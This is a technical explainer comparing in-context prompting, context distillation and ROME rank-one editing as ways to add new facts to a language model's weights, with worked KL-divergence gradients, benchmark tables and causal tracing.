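# Context distillation and rank-one editing as ways to give a language model new facts

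## Three ways to give a language model a new fact

A large language model stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The weights therefore lack later facts, such as the name of a company's new chief executive or a new product. Context distillation and rank-one editing can add such a fact to the weights without training the model again from scratch. Context distillation trains the model to answer as it would if the fact were in its prompt. Rank-one editing computes a small change to one matrix inside the model. The third way, which is much simpler, is to write the fact into the prompt every time and leave the weights alone.

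### From text to the next word

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, the model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. The model states facts the same way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the rank-one editing method ROME, gives the example of "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT reliably continues with "Seattle". Researchers in this field often say that a model "believes" a fact, usually meaning only that it answers as if the fact were true.

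The weights and the prompt determine the distribution. The weights stay the same in every conversation, while the prompt is the text the model is given in a particular one. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that the gains a model gets from extra text in the prompt disappear when the text is removed. The extra text also takes computation on every run, and only a limited amount fits.

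The models in question are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector that runs up through the stack, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Each layer has two parts that do this. Attention moves information between tokens, reading from the stream of an earlier token and writing to the stream of a later one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one token's vector at a time, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

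$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into next-token probabilities.

When a fact is in the prompt, attention can carry information from its tokens to the position where the model predicts the answer. A fact in the weights has no tokens in the prompt, so some matrix has to produce it when the model processes the relevant name. Meng and colleagues argue that this happens mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers.

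### One fact, three routes

Most papers on this topic represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The running example here is (McDonald's, CEO, Robert Sterling), from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* by Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026). Gao and colleagues invented Sterling and other officeholders for a test set named FictBio, so that the model's existing associations with real people could not help or hinder it. They had another model, Gemini 3, write a short biography of each person and a news item about the person's appointment.

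The first way to give the model a new fact is to put "The CEO of McDonald's is Robert Sterling" in front of the question, which makes it an in-context fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) open their prompts with "Imagine that", because the new statement may contradict what the model learned in training. Adding the statement to the prompt doesn't change the weights, so this method also serves as the in-context baseline for the methods that do.

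Context distillation needs two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets the news item about Sterling's appointment followed by a question. The student gets the same question, usually without the news item (Gao and colleagues drop it at random 90% of the time). Training then adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a different model, often a bigger one. Here, as Snell and colleagues stress, the two start with identical weights, so the difference between their prompts drives the training. After training, the student no longer needs the news item in its prompt.

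Rank-one editing changes a weight matrix directly and uses almost no questions and answers. ROME takes the vector that represents "McDonald's" inside one MLP layer and searches for an output vector that would make the model continue "The CEO of McDonald's is" with "Robert Sterling". It then uses a formula to change one of the layer's matrices so that the first vector produces the second. The change is called rank-one because it is the outer product of two vectors, and it acts along a single input direction. ROME is a locate-and-edit method, meaning that it first identifies the weights thought to hold a fact and then alters them.

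The methods start from different information, which complicates comparisons between them. ROME works from a bare triple, while Gao and colleagues gave their teacher models a story with a date and a reason for the change. When they gave the teachers only the bare facts, the distilled models did substantially worse, so some of distillation's apparent advantage over editing may come from using stories instead of triples.

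### Repeating a fact and using it

After one of these methods is applied, a model might answer "Robert Sterling" when someone asks who runs McDonald's. That answer alone doesn't show how well the model can use the new fact. Researchers distinguish at least four abilities, and the scores that Gao and colleagues report for ROME differ widely across them. Each score is the percentage of FictBio questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly without step-by-step reasoning. The questions in the table illustrate the kind of test.

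| Ability | Question of this kind | Usual name | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fact | Who is the CEO of McDonald's? | Efficacy | 90.3 |
| Answer a paraphrase | Who is in charge at McDonald's these days? | Paraphrase score | 37.7 |
| Leave other facts alone | In which country did McDonald's start? | Specificity, locality | 76.3 |
| Use the fact in an inference | What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling? | Propagation, portability | 3.0 |

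The unedited model scored 97.0 on the locality questions, so after editing with ROME, the model lost about a fifth of the neighbouring facts it used to get right. These numbers probably understate how well ROME works. Gao and colleagues applied all of FictBio's 38 new facts in one batch, while Meng and colleagues built ROME as a research tool for editing one fact at a time. In their own tests, on the much smaller GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one on 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. Their criterion is also easier to meet, because a model can pass without ever producing the new object as its answer.

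Specificity is on the list because high efficacy alone is easy to achieve. Meng and colleagues reached 100% efficacy on the model GPT-J with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the new sentence, but the fine-tuned model then got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. One of their test edits changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After two of the rival editing methods had applied it, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. The choice of control questions matters a lot because such damage mostly affects subjects close to the edited one. Meng and colleagues found that testing facts drawn at random from a large pool barely detects it.

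The rest of the comparison depends on propagation. Cohen and colleagues call the other facts that must change along with an edit its ripple effect. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes, and probably his country of residence too. Ripple effects range from small to very large. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Cohen and colleagues sort their tests for these effects by six criteria. The slogan question is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer requires chaining two or more facts. The model has to get from Sterling to McDonald's, and from there to the slogan "I'm lovin' it", which it presumably already knew.

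The slogan question is also difficult because it never mentions McDonald's. An edit that responds to the vector for "McDonald's" can't take effect until the model has worked out which company the question is about, and to do that the model must use the new fact in reverse, from object to subject. Meng and colleagues state that ROME's edits are directional and that the reverse statement needs its own edit. Many of FictBio's test questions also leave the edited subject unnamed, but they use the fact in its original direction. For example, one asks for the head of government of Konishi Yukinaga's country of citizenship without naming Japan.

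The missing name explains at most part of ROME's portability score of 3.0. A model that reasons step by step can write "Japan" itself and continue from there, yet when Gao and colleagues allowed such reasoning, ROME's portability fell to 0.9 and its score on the direct question fell from 90.3 to 5.3. The model seems to produce the edited fact only under conditions close to those the edit was fitted to.

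### New facts and replaced beliefs

Cohen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of edit. A modification replaces an object that the model already has, turning $(e, r, o)$ into $(e, r, o^*)$, where $e$ is the subject. An injection supplies a fact that the model lacks. It fills an empty slot if the relation has a single value, such as a date of birth, and adds an entry to the set if the relation can have many values, such as siblings. The kind of edit depends on the model as much as on the fact. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT as its running example. A model whose training text ends before November 2022 has no facts about ChatGPT, so telling it what ChatGPT is would be an injection.

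The Sterling fact falls between the two. McDonald's has a real chief executive whom the model has very likely read about, so the edit has to replace that person. The other name in the triple, "Robert Sterling", has no history, so the model has to form any associations with it from scratch.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of edit seem to behave differently. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) reports that models largely keep their prior knowledge when they learn something entirely new, whereas attempts to overwrite what they already know lead to "catastrophic forgetting of even unrelated information". New facts can also conflict with a model's knowledge to different degrees. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) sort invented facts into four groups by how hard they should be to implant. The easiest are events after the model's training data ends, which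 nothing in that data contradicts, and the hardest are "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Much of the evidence on replacement comes from counterfactual edits, which swap a true fact for a false one. If the new object starts out improbable, a successful edit can't be mistaken for something the model would have said anyway. But these edits are also odd test cases. Gao and colleagues describe a distilled model that correctly recalled its new fact, that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled it "fictional" while reasoning and went back to its earlier knowledge. A realistic change of chief executive is much more plausible, so a method that fails on the Thaw marriage may still work well on Sterling. Success on blank entities like ChatGPT doesn't show that a method can replace an existing fact.

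### Same answers, same storage?

The first question in comparing these methods is behavioural, whether distilled facts propagate as in-context facts do. Padmanabhan and colleagues took up distillation because earlier methods could teach a model that Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom, but the updated model struggled to draw inferences from that fact, such as what Sunak might do tomorrow. Models can draw such inferences when the information is in the prompt. The second question is about mechanism, whether the model stores and retrieves the two kinds of fact in the same way.

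The model cannot use a distilled fact and an in-context fact in the same way at the start of the computation, because the distilled fact is stored in the weights and the in-context fact is in the prompt's tokens. Even so, by the time the model has processed "the company led by Robert Sterling", it might have built much the same internal vector in both cases, which the later layers would then process in the same way. Or it might reach the same answer through a different computation.

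Context distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities, so agreement between their outputs is the goal of training. That agreement, even with good propagation of the new fact, is little evidence of how the student produces its answers, because many different settings of the weights can give the same answers to a given set of questions.

Two ways of giving a model a fact can also lead to similar inferences without storing the fact in the same way. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, either through carefully written system prompts or by training the model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. With both methods, the model used the false facts to a similar degree in coding tasks and in rough estimates several inferential steps away. The experimenters then told the models to scrutinise what they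 had been taught, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often stopped affirming the fact, while the document-trained models mostly kept affirming it, except when it was among the most implausible. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors, also distinguished the prompted falsehoods from genuine knowledge but often failed to distinguish the trained-in ones. Training on documents is not context distillation, so these results don't show whether distilled facts would be more like the prompted facts or the trained-in ones.

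Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found something similar with the smaller model Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They also used a tool that translates middle-layer vectors into words. When the prompt contained a false fact, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. Sutradhar and Roger then trained a version of the model to stop citing the prompt, and they acknowledge that training against one of their own measures of belief makes that measure less trustworthy. Context distillation has the same problem because it trains the model to match the teacher's answers. Evidence about storage therefore has to come from inside the model or from tests that the training did not target, such as having a user express doubt or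 changing the weights later.

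## How context distillation puts a fact into the weights

Askell and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* so that a model would keep behaving like a helpful assistant without the long prompt that had made it do so. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, Askell's group trained on generic text from the language model's own training corpus. That is a reasonable choice for a prompt about general conduct, which bears on almost any text, but a poor one for a fact about one company, because hardly any of the text would mention the company.

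Snell and colleagues turned the idea into a general recipe. The developer supplies a source of task inputs, separate templates for turning each input into the teacher's and student's prompts, and a rule for extracting the final answer from the teacher's output. In one test, the teacher's prompt contained a task description with examples, while the student's contained only the raw input. The student's average score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7 across ten tasks, compared with 43.4 for the teacher.

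Another of their experiments shows how the choice of inputs can go wrong. They trained a student to associate index numbers such as "[0]" with tasks, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number had appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student scored 68% on a task if given the right number and 61% if given a wrong one, because it had mostly learned to recognise the kind of input. When every number had appeared with inputs from all the tasks, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one. A student can take the same shortcut with facts. If every training question about a chief executive concerns McDonald's, it can match the teacher perfectly in training by learning to answer "Robert Sterling" for any company.

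### The algorithm, step by step

Padmanabhan and colleagues adapted the recipe to facts about entities. They start from one sentence that defines the entity, usually the first sentence of its Wikipedia page, and they call the text on which the student trains the transfer set. With "The CEO of McDonald's is Robert Sterling" as the definition, the procedure would run like this:

1. A language model writes five continuations of the definition, each up to 40 tokens long. The writer can be a stronger model (they used GPT-3.5) or the very model that is about to be trained. One continuation might be "McDonald's chief executive, Robert Sterling, met investors in Chicago." If a continuation lacks the entity's name, the name goes at the front.
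2. The teacher and the student start as copies of the model, and only the student's weights will change.
3. The teacher reads the definition followed by a continuation. At each position in the continuation it returns a probability for every token that could come next.
4. The student reads the continuation without the definition and returns its own probabilities at the same positions.
5. The training program measures the gap between the two distributions at each position after the entity's name, averages the gaps, and adjusts the student's weights a little to shrink the average. It usually does this five times for each continuation.

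The gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Write $d$ for the definition, $c$ for the continuation and $\ell$ for the position where the entity's name ends. The loss for one continuation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|c|-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{D}_{t,\,|d|+j}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_{s,\,j}\big),$$

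where $\mathcal{D}_t$ and $\mathcal{D}_s$ are the teacher's and student's distributions. The teacher's index is larger by $|d|$ only because its text begins with the definition.

The sum starts after the name because nothing before it indicates to the student that the text is about McDonald's. Training the student to match the teacher on those earlier tokens would teach it to expect McDonald's in all sorts of text. Each continuation has around 30 tokens after the name, so the whole transfer set for one entity gives the student about 150 positions to learn from.

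The student learns almost nothing at most of those positions, which is a large part of the method's appeal. In the sentence about Sterling, the definition makes "Robert" and "Sterling" far more likely but hardly affects "investors" or "in". Where the definition makes little difference, the teacher and student already predict nearly the same probabilities, so the divergence between them is close to zero. Its gradient, which determines the direction and size of the change to the weights, is also close to zero.

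Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentence would raise the probability of each token that comes next, including "Chicago", although the definition gives no reason to expect it. Continuations contain many such invented details. Given a one-line definition of the Korean pop group NewJeans, LLaMA-2 wrote one continuation that listed four members and another that listed five entirely different ones. Fine-tuning would train the student on both lists. Distillation instead trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position, and a teacher that is uncertain about a name will tend to spread its probability over many names.

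Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each token's likelihood with and without the definition to see which tokens it affects. Likelihood typically rose most for tokens copied from the definition and barely changed for many others. But some tokens that weren't in the definition also became much more likely, such as "Dhaka" when the definition mentioned Bangladesh. The transfer set can therefore include some of the fact's consequences as well as its wording, if the teacher can infer them from the definition. This may be why their distilled models drew inferences from new facts better than fine-tuned ones did.

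All the model's outputs depend on the same weights, so a training step that raises the probability of "Sterling" can also change predictions about other things. If this makes the student differ from the teacher at a position in the transfer set, the loss pushes the prediction back toward the teacher's. The loss includes no such correction for text outside the set.

To find out where the injected information comes from, they also swapped parts of the procedure. Their measure was perplexity on test sentences about the entity, where a lower figure means that the model finds the right words less surprising. These are the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

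| Definition given to the teacher | Transfer set | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 31.0 |
| Another entity's | The entity's own | 33.6 |
| The entity's own | Other entities' | 28.9 |
| The entity's own | Other entities', with the right name put in front | 26.7 |
| The entity's own | The entity's own | 25.3 |

The student ended up worse than before training when the definition was wrong, even though the continuations were about the right entity. Unrelated continuations produced most of the improvement when the definition was right and the entity's name was placed before them. So the fact comes mainly from the definition, through the teacher's probabilities, and the continuations mostly supply places where those probabilities can differ from the student's. Varying the continuations still helps. Ten updates lowered perplexity to 25.3 with one repeated continuation and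 to 23.5 with ten different ones.

### Two directions of KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and for new facts the direction turns out to matter a great deal. Let $\pi_T(a)$ be the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi_\theta(a)$ the student's. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)=\sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}.$$

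Training acts on these through the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For forward KL the gradient on the logit of token $a$ is simply

$$\pi_\theta(a)-\pi_T(a).$$

For reverse KL it is

$$\pi_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)\right].$$

Because of the factor in front of the bracket, the whole expression is almost zero when the student gives a token almost no probability, however high a probability the teacher gives it.

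Suppose that only two tokens, "Sterling" and one other surname, can follow "The CEO of McDonald's is Robert". The teacher, which has the news in its context, gives "Sterling" a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL is then about 5.89 and reverse KL about 2.29, a ratio of about 2.6. The gradients on the "Sterling" logit differ much more, at about −0.899 for forward KL and −0.009 for reverse KL. A negative gradient means that training raises the logit, so forward KL pushes "Sterling" up roughly a hundred times as hard. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with the teacher always at 0.9.

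| Student's probability for "Sterling" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 12.11 | 2.30 | −0.900 | −0.000016 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 | 2.29 | −0.899 | −0.009 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | −0.800 | −0.396 |

With reverse KL, the lower the probability the student assigns to the new name, the smaller the gradient on that name. The gradient on the other surname doesn't make up for this, because the gradients across the vocabulary sum to zero. With two tokens, the gradients are equally tiny and opposite in sign. Once the student assigns "Sterling" a probability of 10%, though, the gradients from forward and reverse KL differ by only a factor of two.

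Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) derive the reverse-KL gradient in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*. They note that forward and reverse KL have the same target, since both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher. But training with reverse KL starts very slowly on the tokens that a new fact requires, and because the number of training steps is limited, a run may end before the student learns them.

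Padmanabhan and colleagues used forward KL. They also divided both models' logits by two before comparing them, which is a standard way to flatten distributions. In the two-token example, this would raise the student's probability from 0.001 to about 0.03 and lower the teacher's from 0.9 to 0.75.

### Whose text the student trains on

The second choice is the source of the text on which the program compares the two models. In off-policy distillation, the text is fixed in advance or comes from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer without the context, and the teacher, which has the context, gives its probabilities at every position of that answer.

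A student trained only on the teacher's text has had no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, yet in use it must continue from its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On-policy training addresses this by training the student on text it generates itself. On-policy distillation, normally with reverse KL, has worked well for passing on behaviour that a prompt induces. Cho and colleagues asked whether it also works for knowledge that the student lacks.

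In one test, the teacher and student were both copies of Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher's prompt held a list of 64 lines of the form "The code for {key} is {code}", with every code drawn at random so that prior knowledge was useless. The student never saw the list and had to learn to answer "What is the code for {key}?" The codes were 2 to 128 characters long and drawn from sets of 2 to 62 different characters, so the experimenters could vary how unpredictable each character was separately from the length of the code. For each setting, they tried both directions of KL, on the teacher's text and on the student's.

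Reverse KL did badly no matter where the text came from. In the easiest setting with plotted learning curves, both forward-KL runs levelled off within 100 training steps, while both reverse-KL runs were still climbing when training stopped at step 400. As the set of possible characters grew, the student gave each correct character a lower starting probability, and the reverse-KL runs increasingly failed to learn the codes. Forward KL stayed at its ceiling throughout when the code length was held fixed. The gradient formula predicts all of these results.

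With forward KL, it began to matter whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, but only for long codes. Suppose a code begins ABCD and the student's first guess is X. The teacher can still correct that first position, because the preceding text is the same whoever writes the code, but every later comparison follows a wrong beginning. The student practices continuing from X and not from A, so it has to get the first character right before it can learn the second. The teacher's text, by contrast, puts the student at A, AB and ABC within a single update. Recall stayed near the ceiling at all lengths on the teacher's text but collapsed beyond a few dozen tokens on the student's own text.

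Longer codes are also harder to guess, so Cho and colleagues compared 23-token and 64-token codes that were almost equally improbable under the untrained model. Student-written text worked for the 23-token codes but failed for the 64-token ones. It did work for 64-token codes made of more predictable characters. Length therefore matters separately from how hard the whole code is to guess, but the length at which student-written text starts to fail depends on how predictable each token is.

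Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". With off-policy training, Qwen3-4B learned answers of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens at about the same speed. With on-policy training, it began to succeed on the 4-token answers first and on the 32-token ones last. Their on-policy training used reverse KL by default, so part of the delay may come from the loss rather than from training on the model's own text. The experiment also had only eight facts for each answer length.

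Robert Sterling's name is only two or three tokens long, so the queue would hardly slow down learning it. The direction of the KL divergence would matter much more, because a model that strongly predicts another name for the person who runs McDonald's may give the new one a very low probability. Both problems apply to a news story or a technical document, where one unfamiliar detail follows another.

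### Correcting the student only where it needs it

Cho and colleagues propose a compromise. At each position they compute the forward KL from teacher to student, $\kappa_t$, and turn it into a number between 0 and 1 that they call a gate:

$$g_t = 1-e^{-\kappa_t/\tau}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how large a disagreement must be before the gate opens. The next token in the training text comes from a mixture of the teacher's distribution, weighted by the gate's value $g_t$, and the student's, weighted by $1-g_t$. The loss at that position uses the same weights, with $g_t$ on forward KL and $1-g_t$ on reverse KL.

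In the Sterling example, $\kappa_t$ is 5.89. With $\tau=0.3$, the value used for one of the paper's models, the gate is effectively fully open, so the teacher picks the next token and the student gets the strong forward gradient. At a position where the divergence is only 0.01, the gate is about 0.03 and training is almost purely on-policy. As the student learns the name, the gate at the name's position closes.

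They tested the method on real documents: research papers from QASPER and biomedical articles from BioASQ, both question-answering benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of 20 documents per benchmark. A large model wrote the training questions for each document, and the model under study answered them with the document in its context, producing about 600 to 1,300 question–answer pairs per document. The trained models then answered roughly 100 other questions per document without the document in context. The QASPER score, F1, measures word overlap with the reference answer. The BioASQ score, mean reciprocal rank, is higher when the correct answer is nearer the top of a ranked list.

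| Method | QASPER, Llama-3.1-8B | QASPER, Qwen3-8B | BioASQ, Llama-3.1-8B | BioASQ, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no document | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.302 | 0.324 | 0.276 |
| Fixed teacher answers, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.391 |
| Fixed teacher answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.485 | 0.373 | 0.446 | 0.373 |
| Fresh teacher answers at every step, forward KL | 0.515 | 0.430 | 0.464 | 0.413 |
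| Gated | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.486 | 0.426 |
| No training, document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.748 | 0.713 |

Even the best form of distillation here loses a large part of the benefit of having the document in the prompt. On QASPER, putting the document in Llama's prompt raises F1 by 0.616. On-policy distillation recovers 39% of that gain, and the gated version recovers 67%. For Qwen3-8B, the gated version recovers 52%.

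The gate accounts for only part of the improvement from 0.390 to 0.558. Having the teacher write fresh answers at every step, with forward KL, already reaches 0.515. On Llama with BioASQ, the gate's lead over that simpler method could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues varied the loss and the source of the text separately in that setting, and reverse KL scored between 0.309 and 0.324 whoever wrote the text. With the student's own text, switching to forward KL alone raised the score to 0.450.

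Their most informative result is that the teacher is needed at only a few positions. With $\tau=3$, the gate was more than half open at only 3.8% of tokens before training and 1.6% after it, yet the BioASQ score reached 0.469. A constant gate that gave the teacher a quarter of the weight everywhere scored 0.445, no better than a selective gate that gave the teacher 2–3% on average. This agrees with what Padmanabhan and colleagues saw in single sentences. A document changes a model's predictions mainly at a small share of the tokens.

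This training considerably weakens a model's general performance. Gated training on a QASPER paper lowered Llama's average over six general benchmarks from 0.517 to 0.415. Every other method also caused a loss, though ordinary fine-tuning caused a slightly smaller one, to 0.444. A few of the trained models failed completely, and the worst answered 105 of 106 questions with the same word. On the few questions written by people, most differences between the methods were indistinguishable from noise, and fine-tuned Llama scored slightly above the gated version on QASPER.

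### Mixing tokens and rewriting spans

Two other methods from 2026 also combine the teacher's text with the student's. *MixSD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses how much else a model forgets when it learns new facts. It runs the original model both with and without the fact in the prompt, and a weighted coin flip at each position decides which of the two supplies the next token. A rule-based check rejects texts with the wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The aim is for the model to learn the fact in wording it would have been likely to use anyway.

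On a set of invented facts, plain fine-tuning gave Qwen3-8B perfect recall but cut its average on five general benchmarks from 72.2 to 46.1. When half the tokens were drawn from the model without the fact, recall was 97% and the benchmark average was 72.4. When 70% were drawn from that model, recall dropped to 73%. The protection is weaker in small models. Qwen3-1.7B's average fell from 56.5 to 40.3 with the half-and-half mix, compared with 14.3 after plain fine-tuning.

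Liu and colleagues also ran on-policy distillation with forward KL, which reached at least 99% recall on all three Qwen3 models. That fits the key-code results, since the answers in this set are short names. It is harder to explain why, when all the tokens came from the model that had seen the fact, replacing the fine-tuning loss with forward KL lowered recall on the three models from 96–100% to 34–61%. Snell and colleagues had preferred KL because training on single sampled tokens discards the rest of the teacher's distribution and makes the gradients noisy. In Cho and colleagues' table, ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's fixed answers beats forward KL for Llama but loses to it for Qwen3-8B. Matching the teacher's full distribution, the defining feature of distillation, is therefore not reliably the quickest way to get a fact into a model.

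Localized context distillation, the method of Hao and colleagues, works on longer stretches of text. The student first writes a complete attempt. The same model, given feedback, then marks the span where the attempt went wrong and writes a hint. With the hint in its prompt, the teacher rewrites only that span, continuing from the student's own words. The student trains only on the rewritten part. Hao and colleagues developed the method for mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, and their experiment with invented facts compares only the two older approaches.

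A distilled model can improve without absorbing what the teacher's prompt says. On competition mathematics, on-policy distillation with correct solutions in the teacher's prompt raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.6 points, but an instruction to reason briefly, which contained no mathematics, raised it by 17.5 points. Tests that use random codes and invented names rule this out for facts, because a change of style won't produce the right code.

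### Which weights change

The distillation loss doesn't specify which layers or matrices to change, so gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce it. Hao and colleagues trained all the parameters of their models. A developer could choose to train only part of the network, but the loss doesn't determine which part.

Methods that teach the same facts about equally well can move the weights by very different amounts. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues on invented facts, plain fine-tuning and on-policy distillation both gave Qwen3-8B at least 99% recall, but distillation moved the weights about three times as far from their starting point. Distillation also lowered scores on general benchmarks less. Across some 40 checkpoints of that model, the size of the change had almost no correlation with forgetting (0.10). Forgetting correlated more strongly (0.57) with a measure of whether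 the change ran along directions to which the original model was especially sensitive.

To measure how widely training changes the weights, Hao and colleagues compared 36 attention matrices of Qwen3-8B before and after 100 steps of training on mathematics. The share of entries that changed by more than 0.1% was 44.6% after on-policy distillation, 45.9% after off-policy distillation and 32.7% after the localized version. These runs taught the model to solve problems, so teaching it a single fact might change the weights less. The comparison also left out the MLP matrices, where Meng and colleagues place the recall of facts.

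## How rank-one editing puts a fact into the weights

In context distillation, gradient descent determines which weights change. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so someone has to choose the layer first. Meng and colleagues chose it using causal tracing, which looks for points in the computation where restoring a single vector brings back the right answer.

### Finding a layer to edit

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about and will probably answer wrongly. The third run repeats the corrupted one with a single repair: at one token and one layer, the experimenter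 puts back the vector saved from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried something the answer depends on. The indirect effect of a vector $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_{*}[o],$$

where $o$ is the right answer and the star marks the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector helped most at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first result is no surprise, since the model is about to answer there. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points,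 compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector identifying the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing. The 6.6 points came from restoring about ten consecutive layers at once, so the information seems to build up over many layers. Individual examples can also differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring these methods, rewording the prompt moved the peak. Tracing put the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for one prompt, but at layer 12 when the prompt began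 "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of".

ROME edits only one layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, and for GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18, at the centre of the MLPs' causal effect.

### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

In GPT-2 XL, an MLP's first matrix expands a token's vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and its second shrinks the result back to 1,600. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues proposed treating each intermediate number as a memory cell. The first matrix holds a key for each cell, which detects some pattern in the text. The second holds a value for each cell, a vector that the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the pattern matched.

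Meng and colleagues use "key" and "value" in a coarser sense, where the key $k$ is the whole vector of 6,400 numbers that enters the second matrix and the value $v$ is the whole vector of 1,600 numbers that comes out. If the columns of $K$ are the keys the layer has learned to map and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, then training has found a matrix $W$ for which $WK \approx V$. On this view, individual cells don't need to have a meaning. To store the Sterling fact, ROME needs a key that stands for McDonald's, a value that makes the model answer "Robert Sterling", and a new matrix that maps that key to that value.

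To find the key, the program runs the model on text ending in "McDonald's" and records the vector entering the second matrix at the last token of the name. This vector depends somewhat on the preceding words, so the program averages it over a few dozen short, random openings. Leaving the openings out lowered ROME's overall score on counterfactual edits from 89.2 to 86.1.

The averaged key contains nothing about chief executives, so the edited layer will produce something close to the new value whenever the model reads "McDonald's", even if the question is about hamburgers. Only the value and the layers that use it can limit the edit to the right relation.

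ROME finds the value by gradient descent on a single vector, with the model's weights fixed. It substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP's output at the last token of "McDonald's", runs the rest of the model on "The CEO of McDonald's is", and adjusts $z$ over at most 20 steps to make "Robert Sterling" more probable. A second term in the loss penalises any change in what the model predicts after "McDonald's is a", so that the model still describes McDonald's as a fast-food chain. This term is meant to stop the edit from changing what kind of thing the subject is, which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", but it doesn't always work. When they edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

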